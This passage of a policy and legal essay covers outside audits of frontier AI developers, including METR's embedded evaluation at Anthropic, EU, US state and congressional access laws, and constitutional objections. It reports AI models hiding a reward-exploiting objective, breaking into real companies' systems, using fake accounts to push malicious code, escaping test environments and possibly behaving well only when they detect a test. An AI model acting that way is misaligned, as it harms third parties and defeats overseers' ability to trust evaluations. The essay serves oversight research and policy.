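An experiment published in 2025 supports the argument. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in the automated system that scored its answers, and not to admit doing so. They asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data identified the hidden objective. The fourth, which could only query the model through an ordinary interface, did not. Searching the training data helped the successful teams a great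 deal, so the result supports access to records as much as access to weights. However, this was a single game with a planted problem, and the teams knew there was something to find, which real auditors don't.

METR's own work shows that records can reveal problems that questioning a model would not. In May 2026, METR published a review of Anthropic's claim that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. Anthropic had based the claim partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no", and that the survey was too small and too crudely worded to provide much evidence about the overall risk. METR still accepted Anthropic's conclusion, largely because of evidence from outside the report, including METR's own tests of the model.

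An auditor therefore benefits from both kinds of evidence. When METR reviewed Anthropic's sabotage risk report on the same model, it combined non-public material with its own estimate of how long a software task the model could complete. A developer's account of what its model can't do, however persuasive, is much easier to trust if an outsider has tried the model on similar work.

Just preparing records for an outsider can also turn up mistakes. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real companies' systems during security tests that were supposed to be simulations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that, while assembling transcripts for METR in August, the company noticed a set its search had missed and found a fourth incident in it. Anthropic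 might have found this incident eventually, but it found it in August because METR was going to look at the transcripts. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

One dispute from AISI's testing shows that a model's outputs alone can't always explain why it behaves well. During an evaluation in 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer into approving malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). AISI and Anthropic both found it the most aggressive model they tested. Newer models behaved better, but AISI and Anthropic disagreed about why. Better training might have made them safer, or they might have recognized the tests and behaved well because of that.

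If an auditor runs the same test a thousand more times and the newer model behaves well every time, the auditor learns almost nothing about which explanation is right, because both predict this result. More realistic tests would help, but the auditor would still have to know whether the model distinguished them from real use.

With white-box access, researchers can look for internal activity that appears when a model recognizes a test, suppress it, and run the test again. If the model then behaves worse, that suggests its earlier good behavior depended partly on recognizing the test. When Anthropic tried this on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, suppressing some of this activity made the model misbehave more often. The method isn't conclusive, because researchers may suppress the wrong activity or disturb something else, and auditors with only black-box access can't use it.

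Reading a model's chain of thought falls somewhere between the two. If a model writes "this is probably a test", the auditor has a useful clue. But this evidence may not remain available. AISI reported in December 2026 that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor were weakening.

### The developer chooses its examiner

The developer usually decides who examines it, what they examine and when. An adverse finding may delay a release or scare off customers, while a favorable one is good publicity. A developer that dislikes a report can choose another evaluator next time. These incentives can affect the work even when both sides act in good faith. An evaluator might ask for a little less, or give the company the benefit of the doubt on a close call, to keep a relationship that it believes makes AI safer.

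Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks the independence rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR from auditing Anthropic. Gyges also thinks METR has too few people and no authority that Anthropic can't take away.

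The last point is the strongest. Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners that regulators station inside the largest banks, but a bank can't dismiss its examiners. METR can do little more than publish a warning. Still, Gyges was writing in September, before METR told the public that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. An evaluator that only wanted to please the company would have left that out.

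METR and SecureBio have disagreed with Anthropic on important points, but in all four reviews of its 2026 risk reports with public results, the reviewer accepted Anthropic's overall judgment that the risk was low. SecureBio agreed about chemical and biological weapons, with considerable uncertainty about new ones. METR agreed about research automation in May and about misalignment in October. In November, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic may have been right each time, but the record doesn't yet include a case in which a reviewer told a developer that its risk was too high, which would be the real test of the arrangement.

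Payment creates a more familiar conflict. METR does not charge AI companies for its evaluations, although it has accepted free access to their models. Anthropic pays the consulting company Accenture directly for its work as an evaluator. Akinai reports that the two companies each expect to spend at least $1 billion in this area over five years. Anthropic would prefer the money to come from a fund with several contributors or from the government, but neither arrangement exists yet. Anthropic defines an independent evaluator as one that holds no shares in the company it evaluates and does not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is so large that it may meet this definition even while taking Anthropic's money, but a small evaluation firm with one big client would find that much harder.

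Someone other than the company's managers could choose the reviewer. The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the company's board, could have requested an outside review of the August report but had not.

### Why developers hold things back

Anthropic gives two main reasons for not publishing everything relevant to safety. Some information could help malicious people, and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of training and computing power. The company would rather show the evidence to evaluators and have them publish reasoned conclusions.

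Anthropic withholds its models' architecture even from METR's embedded team, because evaluators work with several developers and a leak could reach a competitor. Anthropic also thinks architecture seldom matters for assessing risk. When it does matter, the company can make an exception if one of its managers approves.

The worry about leaks has some basis. In March 2026 attackers stole a key that METR used to run publicly available models and used it to spend a substantial amount of METR's credit. In May other attackers probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. According to METR's security update (2026), the attackers got no sensitive information, but METR considered both incidents near-misses and spent more on security afterward.

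Casper and colleagues had already suggested addressing this concern by letting auditors work on the developer's premises or through controlled interfaces, under a legal duty of confidentiality. The team embedded at Anthropic works in a similar way, using company hardware in company offices, so Anthropic's secrets shouldn't need to pass through METR's computers.

Secrecy between competitors is harder to deal with. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, because there are no settled methods yet for measuring whether an AI system might escape human control. Companies' claims about this are mostly too vague for an auditor to confirm or refute. An evaluator's verdict is then just another opinion, and readers can't tell a careful evaluator from one friendly to the company unless they can see its evidence.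 Cotra, who works at METR, also points out that companies learn about their competitors' safety practices mainly from what those competitors publish.

METR's November assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research fell well short of this ideal. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It also warned that much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations, which is when readers most need to see the evidence for themselves.

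Anthropic had a better excuse for removing details here than it would in most safety reviews, because evidence about what speeds up AI research would interest its competitors. It is harder to see what a competitor would gain from an example of a monitoring system missing bad behavior, which is closer to what METR had asked Anthropic to publish in October. Someone who wanted to evade the monitoring might, so security could still justify removing the details.

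Cotra accepts that evaluators can't publish everything. METR described the methods it used to investigate an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, but did not release its prompts or code.

Outside reviews also take up the developer's staff time. SecureBio's review of one section of one report involved two months of questions, each of which someone at Anthropic had to answer. An embedded evaluator can look up many of the answers, but this moves some of the work to the evaluator, which may also be short of staff.

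### Proposals for graded audits

Readers currently have to work out how much weight to give each review. "METR reviewed the report" could describe a few people reading a document or a team spending months inside the company. To address this, Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, and colleagues defined four AI Assurance Levels in *Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026. The levels indicate how much confidence an audit can support. At the lowest, AAL-1, an auditor examines particular systems over a limited period. At AAL-4, the auditor verifies the company's claims continuously and could expect to detect an attempt at deception.

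Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-1 as a starting point for frontier developers generally, with AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. The higher levels would rely less on the company's own statements and more on what auditors could check. The proposal covers a company's security and internal practices as well as its models, since a developer with a well-behaved model can still fail to protect it from theft.

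METR's October review would probably rank low on this scale, because it relied on a single document from the company under review. The embedded team would rank higher, because it has more access and stays longer. It would still fall far short of AAL-4, because Anthropic decides which categories of information to exclude and which passages to delete. An audit meant to catch a deceptive company can't leave those decisions to the company.

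The levels would be useful even if every audit remained voluntary. A bank choosing between two models could ask what level of audit each developer had passed, and a developer that allowed only a brief review could not easily present it as a thorough one. But someone other than the developer and the auditor it had hired would need to assign the level, since both would benefit from a high one.

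## Testing required by law: Europe, the US states and Congress

A developer can end a voluntary testing arrangement when it no longer likes the results. A statute can make testing mandatory, and a regulator enforcing it doesn't have to show that the developer harmed competition, as an antitrust plaintiff would. As of December 2026, the European Union has the power to demand access to frontier models but doesn't appear to have used it. California requires developers to publish safety information but not to give outside testers access, and New York will soon do the same. A bill in Congress would require outside audits.

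Whom a law allows to test a model matters because testers have different incentives. A regulator's staff and the experts it appoints answer to the regulator. An auditor hired by the company may want to be hired again the next year. Independent researchers choose their own questions and usually want to publish their findings.

| Law | Who gets access | To what | When | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
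| EU AI Act, Article 92 | The EU's AI Office, or experts the Commission appoints | General-purpose AI models | When documents don't settle whether the developer complies, or to investigate systemic risk | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 37 | An auditor the company hires | A very large platform's data and premises | Every year | 6% of worldwide turnover |
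| EU Digital Services Act, Article 40 | Regulators, and researchers a national regulator approves | A very large platform's data | On request, with reasons | 6% of worldwide turnover |
| California's SB 53 | Nobody | Nothing | Never | $1 million per violation of its disclosure rules |
| New York's RAISE Act | Nobody | Nothing | Never | $1 million for a first violation of its disclosure rules, $3 million for later ones |
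| FRONTIER Act (a bill) | An auditor the company hires and, at the largest developers, a licensed verifier | Records, staff and systems | Yearly for the auditor, continuously for the verifier | $1 million per violation per day |

### The EU's power to evaluate models

The AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of tasks and which other companies build into their products. The strictest rules apply to models with "systemic risk", roughly the risk of large-scale harm across the EU. The Act presumes a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

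The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, can evaluate a model for either of two reasons, according to the Commission's *Article 92*. It can check whether the developer is obeying the Act, but only if the information it has already requested isn't enough. It can also investigate systemic risk, particularly after its panel of independent scientists raises an alert. Either way, it must first consult a board of national representatives, but doesn't need its consent.

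Article 92 is vague about access, mentioning source code, APIs (connections that let one program send requests to another) and "further appropriate technical means". The European Commission set out the details in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect in August. The Commission can ask for a model's weights, access to the computers that run it, and the ability to inspect and change its internal state during a test. It can ask for everything the developer's own employees can access, as long as this suits the purpose of the evaluation. Anthropic withholds its models' architecture from METR's embedded team, but it would have trouble withholding it from the Commission.

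A developer could technically comply and still make a test useless, for example by running the model so slowly that the test takes months. The regulation therefore lets the Commission set minimum speeds and forbids constraints that would seriously impede the evaluation. The Commission can also make the developer turn off its logging, so that the developer can't see which questions the evaluators asked and train its next model to do well on them.

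Article 92 lets the Commission appoint outside experts to do the work, a legal basis it lacked when it imposed a trustee on Microsoft. The article does not require the developer to pay for the expert.

When choosing an expert, the Commission must consider whether the expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a developer, and whether the expert has had a contract with any developer in at least the past 12 months. A recent contract doesn't automatically disqualify an expert, which is probably wise, since most people who know how to do this work learned it under agreements with developers.

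The experts must keep the developer's secrets and maintain adequate security. A developer can object that an expert isn't qualified or independent, but it can't veto the appointment. The experts have no right to publish what they find, so they can't warn the public as METR did in October. They report to a regulator that can fine the company and, in an urgent case, keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings.

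### What the Commission has done so far

These powers took effect on August 2, 2026 (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). In July the EU had amended the AI Act through a law called the Digital Omnibus, which postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028 (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*) but did not change Article 92.

The Commission had an obvious case to look into. OpenAI had confirmed in July that two of its models had left their test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. 高 reports that Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned about this from a company blog post.

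On August 24 the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to developers of general-purpose models, with extra questions for those whose models pose systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In September, when asked about the OpenAI incidents, a Commission spokesman said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", Cornelißen (2026) reported in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*.

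By late November the Commission had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected, and what the companies had changed. It also asked about reports that new models are harder to monitor. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter in which several advocacy groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell urged the EU to move from asking questions to evaluating models. Nothing made public by early December shows that the Commission has demanded access to a model.

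The AI Office may not have enough people. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Outside experts could help, but the Commission has to find them and manage their work.

The Commission may also lack jurisdiction over the models that most need testing. The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a test environment. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that models a company never releases may still fall under the Act. If that is wrong, a developer could use a powerful model internally for months before the Commission could examine it. The Commission has been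 able to send questions without settling this, but a developer that wanted to refuse access would almost certainly raise it.

The AI Office is also considering arrangements like METR's at Anthropic. In November it invited experts to a January 2027 workshop on embedded evaluators. The European Commission's *Call for participants* lists questions for discussion, including who should grade such evaluators and on what grounds a company may redact or delay their reports.

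### External evaluators under the Code of Practice

Developers can show that they comply with the AI Act by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. A developer that doesn't follow the Code must show compliance in some other way.

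The safety chapter requires outside evaluators to test a model with systemic risk before release, with two exceptions. A developer can skip outside testing if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process. The developer can also skip it after looking for qualified evaluators early enough, for instance with a public call lasting 20 business days, and finding none. This second exception is a weak point while there are so few evaluators, because a developer that offers unattractive terms may truthfully report that nobody suitable applied.

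After release, developers must give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model, its chain of thought, and a version with few safeguards. They also promise not to sue these evaluators for doing or publishing their work, provided the evaluators follow basic rules, such as giving the developer time to fix a flaw before publishing it. This is close to the legal safe harbor that Longpre and colleagues proposed. But each developer picks its evaluators by its own criteria, and a rejected applicant can complain to the AI Office but has no right to access.

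### Audits and researchers under the Digital Services Act

The EU has more experience with compelled access to online platforms. Its Digital Services Act (DSA) has special rules for platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These rules cover an AI model only when it is part of such a service, but they require audits and include a procedure for giving independent researchers access.

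Under Article 37, each of these companies must pay for a yearly audit of whether it complies with the DSA. The company has to give the auditor all relevant data and access to its premises, and answer the auditor's questions. An auditor can't have sold the company related services in the previous year, can't audit it for more than ten years in a row, and can't accept a fee that depends on the result. The company then publishes the report without the confidential information.

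The first reports, published in late 2024, showed that auditors need a clear standard to apply as well as access. The DSA requires "reasonable" measures against risks such as disinformation without specifying how much is reasonable, and some auditors relied on the company's own benchmarks. Some also declined to reach a conclusion on matters the Commission was already investigating, which were often the ones the public cared about most. An auditor asked whether an AI developer's safeguards are adequate would have much the same difficulty.

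Article 40 gives independent researchers a way to get a platform's internal data without depending on the company's goodwill. They apply to the regulator in the country where the platform has its EU base, often Ireland. Each researcher must belong to a research organization, be independent of commercial interests, disclose who funds the work, keep the data secure and publish the results free of charge. If the regulator approves, it sends the request to the platform. The platform has 15 days to object that it doesn't have the data, or that sharing it would create serious security problems or expose trade secrets. If it objects, it must suggest an alternative, and the regulator decides.

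This procedure opened only in October 2025, and the clearest result so far concerns a simpler rule for data already public. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly because X had obstructed researchers who wanted such data, including by prohibiting automated collection in its terms of service. X appealed. The fine shows that a regulator will punish a company for using its terms of service to keep researchers out, which US antitrust law would do only in unusual circumstances.

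The AI Act has no equivalent of Article 40. A researcher who suspects that a model is dangerous can use the AI Office's complaint channel or apply to be one of its appointed experts, but the Office chooses what to investigate.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, is a disclosure law. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, and most of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. When they release a model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. A company that used no outside evaluators can comply by reporting that.

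Developers also have to report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days, and send it regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. They can redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details from what they publish, but they must describe what they cut and why. The law protects certain employees who report dangers. An earlier version would have required annual audits from 2030, but the legislature dropped that requirement before passing the bill.

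SB 53 could still help outside testers indirectly, because it requires a developer to follow its own published framework. If the framework promises independent testing before each major release and the developer skips it, the state's attorney general can seek a penalty. However, the developer can usually change the promise if it publishes its reasons.

Outsiders can't enforce the law themselves. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without safeguards that the company's framework called for. OpenAI said the group had misread the framework. The group had no right to inspect OpenAI's records, so it could only ask the attorney general to investigate.

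New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, after agreeing with the legislature to bring it closer to California's law. It gives developers only 72 hours to report a serious incident and sets up an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee them. It doesn't give outside evaluators a right to test anything either.

### The FRONTIER Act

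The leading bill in Congress would create the access duty that California and New York left out. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues on July 23, 2026, and the House sent it to two committees, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). If Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends in early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

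The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require two kinds of review. A "large" developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, would have to hire an auditor annually to check whether it follows its own safety framework. A "very large" one, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, would also have to hire a verifier licensed by the Commerce Department.

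The auditor's job is fairly well defined, but a developer could pass by making modest commitments and meeting them. The bill tries to prevent this by having the Commerce Department set minimum requirements for frameworks. The verifier has to judge whether the developer's safety measures are good enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. There is no agreed method for calculating either, so two competent verifiers could disagree about the same evidence.

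Both reviewers would get access to the records, staff and systems they reasonably need. Unlike the EU regulation, the bill doesn't specifically mention access to weights, so a developer could argue that a particular review doesn't require them. The developer could also make the auditor read documents on the developer's premises, and restrict copying and note-taking. Any such rules for a verifier would have to be "narrowly tailored" to protect trade secrets and confidential business information, and the verifier would have to report any significant limits on its access.

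The developer would still choose and pay its reviewers. The bill has several ways of reducing the pressure on a verifier to please its client:

- The verifier sends its report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't ask for changes to a finished report before officials see it.
- The Commerce Department can revoke a verifier's license if models it approved turn out to be inadequately protected, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the developer failed to fix it.
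- If officials think a developer has redacted too much from the published report, the Commerce Department can read the original and decide. In the voluntary reviews of Anthropic's models, Anthropic has the final say.

However, people harmed in a catastrophe could sue a licensed verifier only for willful misconduct that caused death or serious injury. This limit on liability would encourage organizations to enter a risky new business, but losing the license would then be the main penalty for careless work.

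The timetable also has a gap. The duty to hire a verifier starts a year after the Commerce Department licenses one with the capacity to take on a client, so the duty never starts if no applicant meets the department's standards.

A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Commerce Secretary, who could suspend the model's release, development or internal use. A first order could last 45 days and a final one 90 days, renewable if the Secretary makes a new finding, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day.

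The FRONTIER Act would bar states from setting their own rules for developers on catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. The sponsors' summary names the California and New York laws, and one from Illinois, as targets. The bar is narrower than the one in Obernolte and Trahan's June discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes as having a three-year bar on state rules. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called that draft the best federal framework yet proposed but thought that overriding so many state laws made it worse than nothing. The FRONTIER Act would preserve general laws, laws protecting minors and rules on how people use AI. But California couldn't require better audits if the Act's audits proved weak.

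Independent researchers would get no access under the bill.

### Anthropic's draft

In October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarizes the bill's terms. Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically assess developers and their frontier models. Developers could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. An evaluator that found an imminent risk of a listed kind would have to report it within 72 hours of finishing the assessment.

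The FRONTIER Act has similar rules on payment and reporting, but it would require verifiers to get a license and show that they are independent of the AI industry. Anthropic's draft would not require evaluators to have a license.

The drafts also differ on what the government could do with an evaluator's warning. Anthropic's draft would let the government block a model only over a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The FRONTIER Act sets the same thresholds but covers a longer list of dangers, and it would let the Commerce Secretary issue an order first and defend it afterward. Under Anthropic's draft, the government would have to convince a court, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety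 bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, called Anthropic's draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make stopping a dangerous model harder than it is now. The head of Anthropic's federal affairs team replied that the draft put the company's existing proposals into legislative language and left out some things the company would like to see in law. Mowshowitz (2026), who quotes this reply in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, objected that when a company circulates a bill, it shows what the company would accept.

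The draft would also have overridden some state laws. In June, Anthropic had urged Congress not to do this without a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks, according to the Miami Herald's *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws*. Stanciuc reported that, after the criticism, Anthropic conceded that the wording on state law was "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it.

### Trade secrets as property

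A developer could challenge an American access law by arguing that it takes the company's property. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use, and the Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that such property can include trade secrets.

Monsanto had to give the Environmental Protection Agency health and safety data to register its pesticides. The agency could use the data to assess competitors' applications and could disclose some of it to the public. The Court's answer depended on the law in force when Monsanto submitted the data. From 1972 to 1978 the law guaranteed confidentiality for data that Monsanto marked as trade secrets, so breaking that guarantee could be a taking. For data submitted after that, the law set out in advance how the agency would use and disclose it. Monsanto could accept those terms in return for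 the right to sell its pesticides, so it had no claim.

This case helps supporters of AI audits more than it hurts them. A new law can set the terms before developers hand anything over. A secret that an evaluator reads under a duty of confidentiality keeps most of its value, because competitors still don't know it. Even if a court found a taking, the usual remedy would be compensation. The Court held that Monsanto couldn't get an injunction while it could still sue the government for payment.

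Developers could cite two later cases. In 2002 a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that made tobacco companies give the state their ingredient lists, which it could then publish. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled that the government couldn't take part of raisin growers' crops without paying, and rejected the argument that growers had agreed to this by choosing to sell raisins. The Court reasoned that selling ordinary produce wasn't a special benefit that the government could attach conditions to, whereas selling a dangerous pesticide was. A court might have to decide whether selling a frontier model is more like selling produce or selling a dangerous pesticide. The bills before Congress apply only to models that could contribute to mass casualties, which supports the comparison to pesticides.

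### Letting people in

In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Supreme Court considered a California rule that let union organizers onto farms for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year. It held that the rule took the farms' right to keep people out, and that the state had to compensate them however little harm the visits did. A developer could make the same argument against a law that put evaluators in its offices. The argument would be weaker against testing over the internet, because nobody would enter the property.

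The Court also said its decision wouldn't end health and safety inspections, because the government may require access as a condition of a permit, license or registration if the access is related to the risk and roughly proportionate to it. The FRONTIER Act would make large developers register before they could develop or operate a frontier model, which could help the government use this exception. But the bill treats registration and audits as separate duties. It would fit the exception more securely if it made accepting audits an explicit condition of registration.

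The Fourth Amendment's limits on searches raise a related problem. In 2015 the Supreme Court struck down a Los Angeles ordinance that let police inspect hotel guest registers on demand, because an owner who refused could be arrested before a neutral official reviewed the request. Under the FRONTIER Act the government would have to go to court to collect a penalty, so a judge would eventually hear the developer's objection. But a developer facing another $1 million for each day it waited might not feel free to object. Letting developers challenge a request quickly, before the penalties began, would solve this.

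### Compelled speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make companies speak, but courts more readily let it require factual, uncontroversial information about a company's own products. The difficult cases involve opinions. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit blocked part of a California law that made online businesses report on how their services might expose children to harmful content. The court held that the state was making companies give opinions on a controversial subject. The same year it ruled against a law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech.

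A developer could argue that SB 53 likewise makes it give an opinion on whether its models might cause a catastrophe. The state would reply that it is asking about the technical hazards of a product, not about which lawful speech is harmful. It could cite a 2025 decision in which the Ninth Circuit rejected compelled-speech and takings claims and upheld an Oregon law requiring drug companies to report information about their prices.

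A recent case on an AI disclosure law also favors the states so far. California requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data. xAI sued, arguing that the law took its trade secrets and compelled it to speak. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to block the law while the case continued, finding that xAI was unlikely to succeed on either claim. The ruling is preliminary, and a summary of training data reveals far less than an auditor would see.

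The compelled-speech argument is weak against requiring access, because a developer that lets an auditor read its records isn't expressing anything. It is stronger against the FRONTIER Act's requirement that developers publish the reviewers' reports on their own websites, because this could make a company distribute criticism it considers wrong. Congress could avoid most of this problem by having the Commerce Department publish the reports.

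## How far the comparison between IBM's rivals and AI auditors holds

Supporters of an AI access law may cite the IBM cases to argue that such a law would be fair and workable. That argument depends on how much an AI auditor has in common with Memorex, Amdahl or Fujitsu.

| | IBM's rivals | AI auditors |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To sell a compatible product | To tell a regulator or the public how risky a model is |
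| What they need | Interface information | The running model, and often its internals and the developer's records |
| Injury if refused | Lost sales | Usually no commercial loss |
| Who can bring a claim | The rival or a competition authority | Usually only a regulator with statutory powers |
| Timing | Early enough to build a product | Early enough to affect the release |
| Secrecy | The rival can keep what it learns to itself | The auditor has to report a conclusion |
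| Payment | The rival pays the owner | The developer, a donor or the government pays the auditor |
| Owner's motive to resist | To keep customers and lead time | To protect secrets and avoid delay or bad publicity |

A rival that got bad information from IBM would soon have found out. If IBM had told Memorex the wrong voltage, Memorex's drive wouldn't have worked. An auditor gets no such warning if a developer hands over a safer version of the model than the one it sells. Every test may run smoothly, and the report will still be wrong about the model on sale.

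In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) simulated a similar deception, in which a developer sometimes answers an auditor's query with the model's response to a different input. They trained 1,500 small classifiers, models that sort inputs into categories, and tested how well a second program could spot the switched answers. It did much better when it could see the classifier's internal layers, because many layers of activity are harder to fake than one answer. An auditor who can't assume the developer is honest therefore has a reason to want access to the model's internals, one that a maker of disk drives never had.

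Refusing an auditor also causes a different kind of injury from shutting out a rival. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic declined in September 2026 to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute. The institute lost no sales. Any harm fell on people who might have relied on its findings, and none of them could show a loss as Telex could.

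Payment differs for a similar reason. Fujitsu could recover its fees to IBM by selling software, but an auditor who publishes a finding for free has no such income. Charging auditors for access would mostly keep nonprofits out. Miles Brundage has suggested a rule under which "auditees can pay but not select", according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

### Do auditors have a stronger claim?

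One argument for auditors is that they don't take the developer's customers. Judge Conti protected IBM's lead time against companies like Memorex, which rented out drives that could each replace one of IBM's. An auditor who studies a model and reports that it is dangerous hasn't built a competing model, so the developer keeps its technical lead.

The public also benefits more directly from a published AI audit, because the information itself is the benefit. Vickers notes that IBM's rivals obviously stood to gain from early disclosure, but that it was less obvious whether consumers would. Customers gained only if a rival used the information to sell them something better or cheaper.

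This argument answers the complaint about free riding, but it doesn't show that audits are harmless. A developer could lose more business from a report that its model attacks other companies' computers than IBM ever lost to a cheap disk drive. If the report is right, that loss isn't a good reason to prevent the audit, since customers are reacting to a real defect. But a mistaken report would harm the developer, whereas when a PCM misunderstood an interface, its own product failed. An access law should therefore let the developer see the findings and reply before publication, but not let it block publication.

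The argument also doesn't create a legal right, since the ruling against CalComp didn't depend on how many customers CalComp had taken from IBM. Most people have no right to enter a company's offices, even if they would do it no harm. Auditors have a stronger case than IBM's rivals had for asking a legislature to give them access, but no better claim to it under existing law.

### Do auditors have a weaker claim?

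The opposing argument is that competition law exists to protect competition, so it has little to offer someone who doesn't compete. This is mostly right in court. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) concludes that it is very hard to win a claim that an AI company is illegally refusing to deal when it blocks outsiders from collecting its data or probing its systems. It points to a dispute over collecting data from LinkedIn, in which the court found the antitrust claims implausible but, on other grounds, stopped LinkedIn from blocking access.

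Writers who apply competition rules to AI access tend to focus on customers and competitors. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) warns that a company running a widely used model could give rival businesses slower service or fewer features than its own products get. It proposes a duty to treat similar buyers alike, which would apply only when evidence showed that the company controlled a bottleneck. Regular audits would enforce the duty without requiring the company to disclose the model's weights. But the auditors would be checking for equal treatment, and a company could treat all its customers equally while giving them a dangerous model. A duty to admit safety testers therefore needs a separate justification.

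Competition law can even hinder outside auditing. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) examines a plan in which competing developers would hire the same auditor and pause some of their work if any one of them failed the auditor's tests. The plan might look like an agreement among competitors to restrict output. The paper adds that if a law or regulator required the pause, developers would not violate antitrust law by complying. Developers who want a common auditor therefore have a reason to support legislation.

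None of this is much of an objection to a safety statute. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) suggests that government buyers could also use their contracts to demand documented interfaces, exportable logs and audit access together. Unlike an independent researcher, a government agency can offer a developer revenue in return.

The other half of the argument, that auditors need more than IBM ever had to disclose, underrates what Fujitsu got. Fujitsu's readers could examine the source code of IBM's main operating system. Recent investigators of AI systems have sometimes had less access. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. Goyal and colleagues recount that the researchers could pursue only seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved, and that OpenAI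 could redact non-public information from their report.

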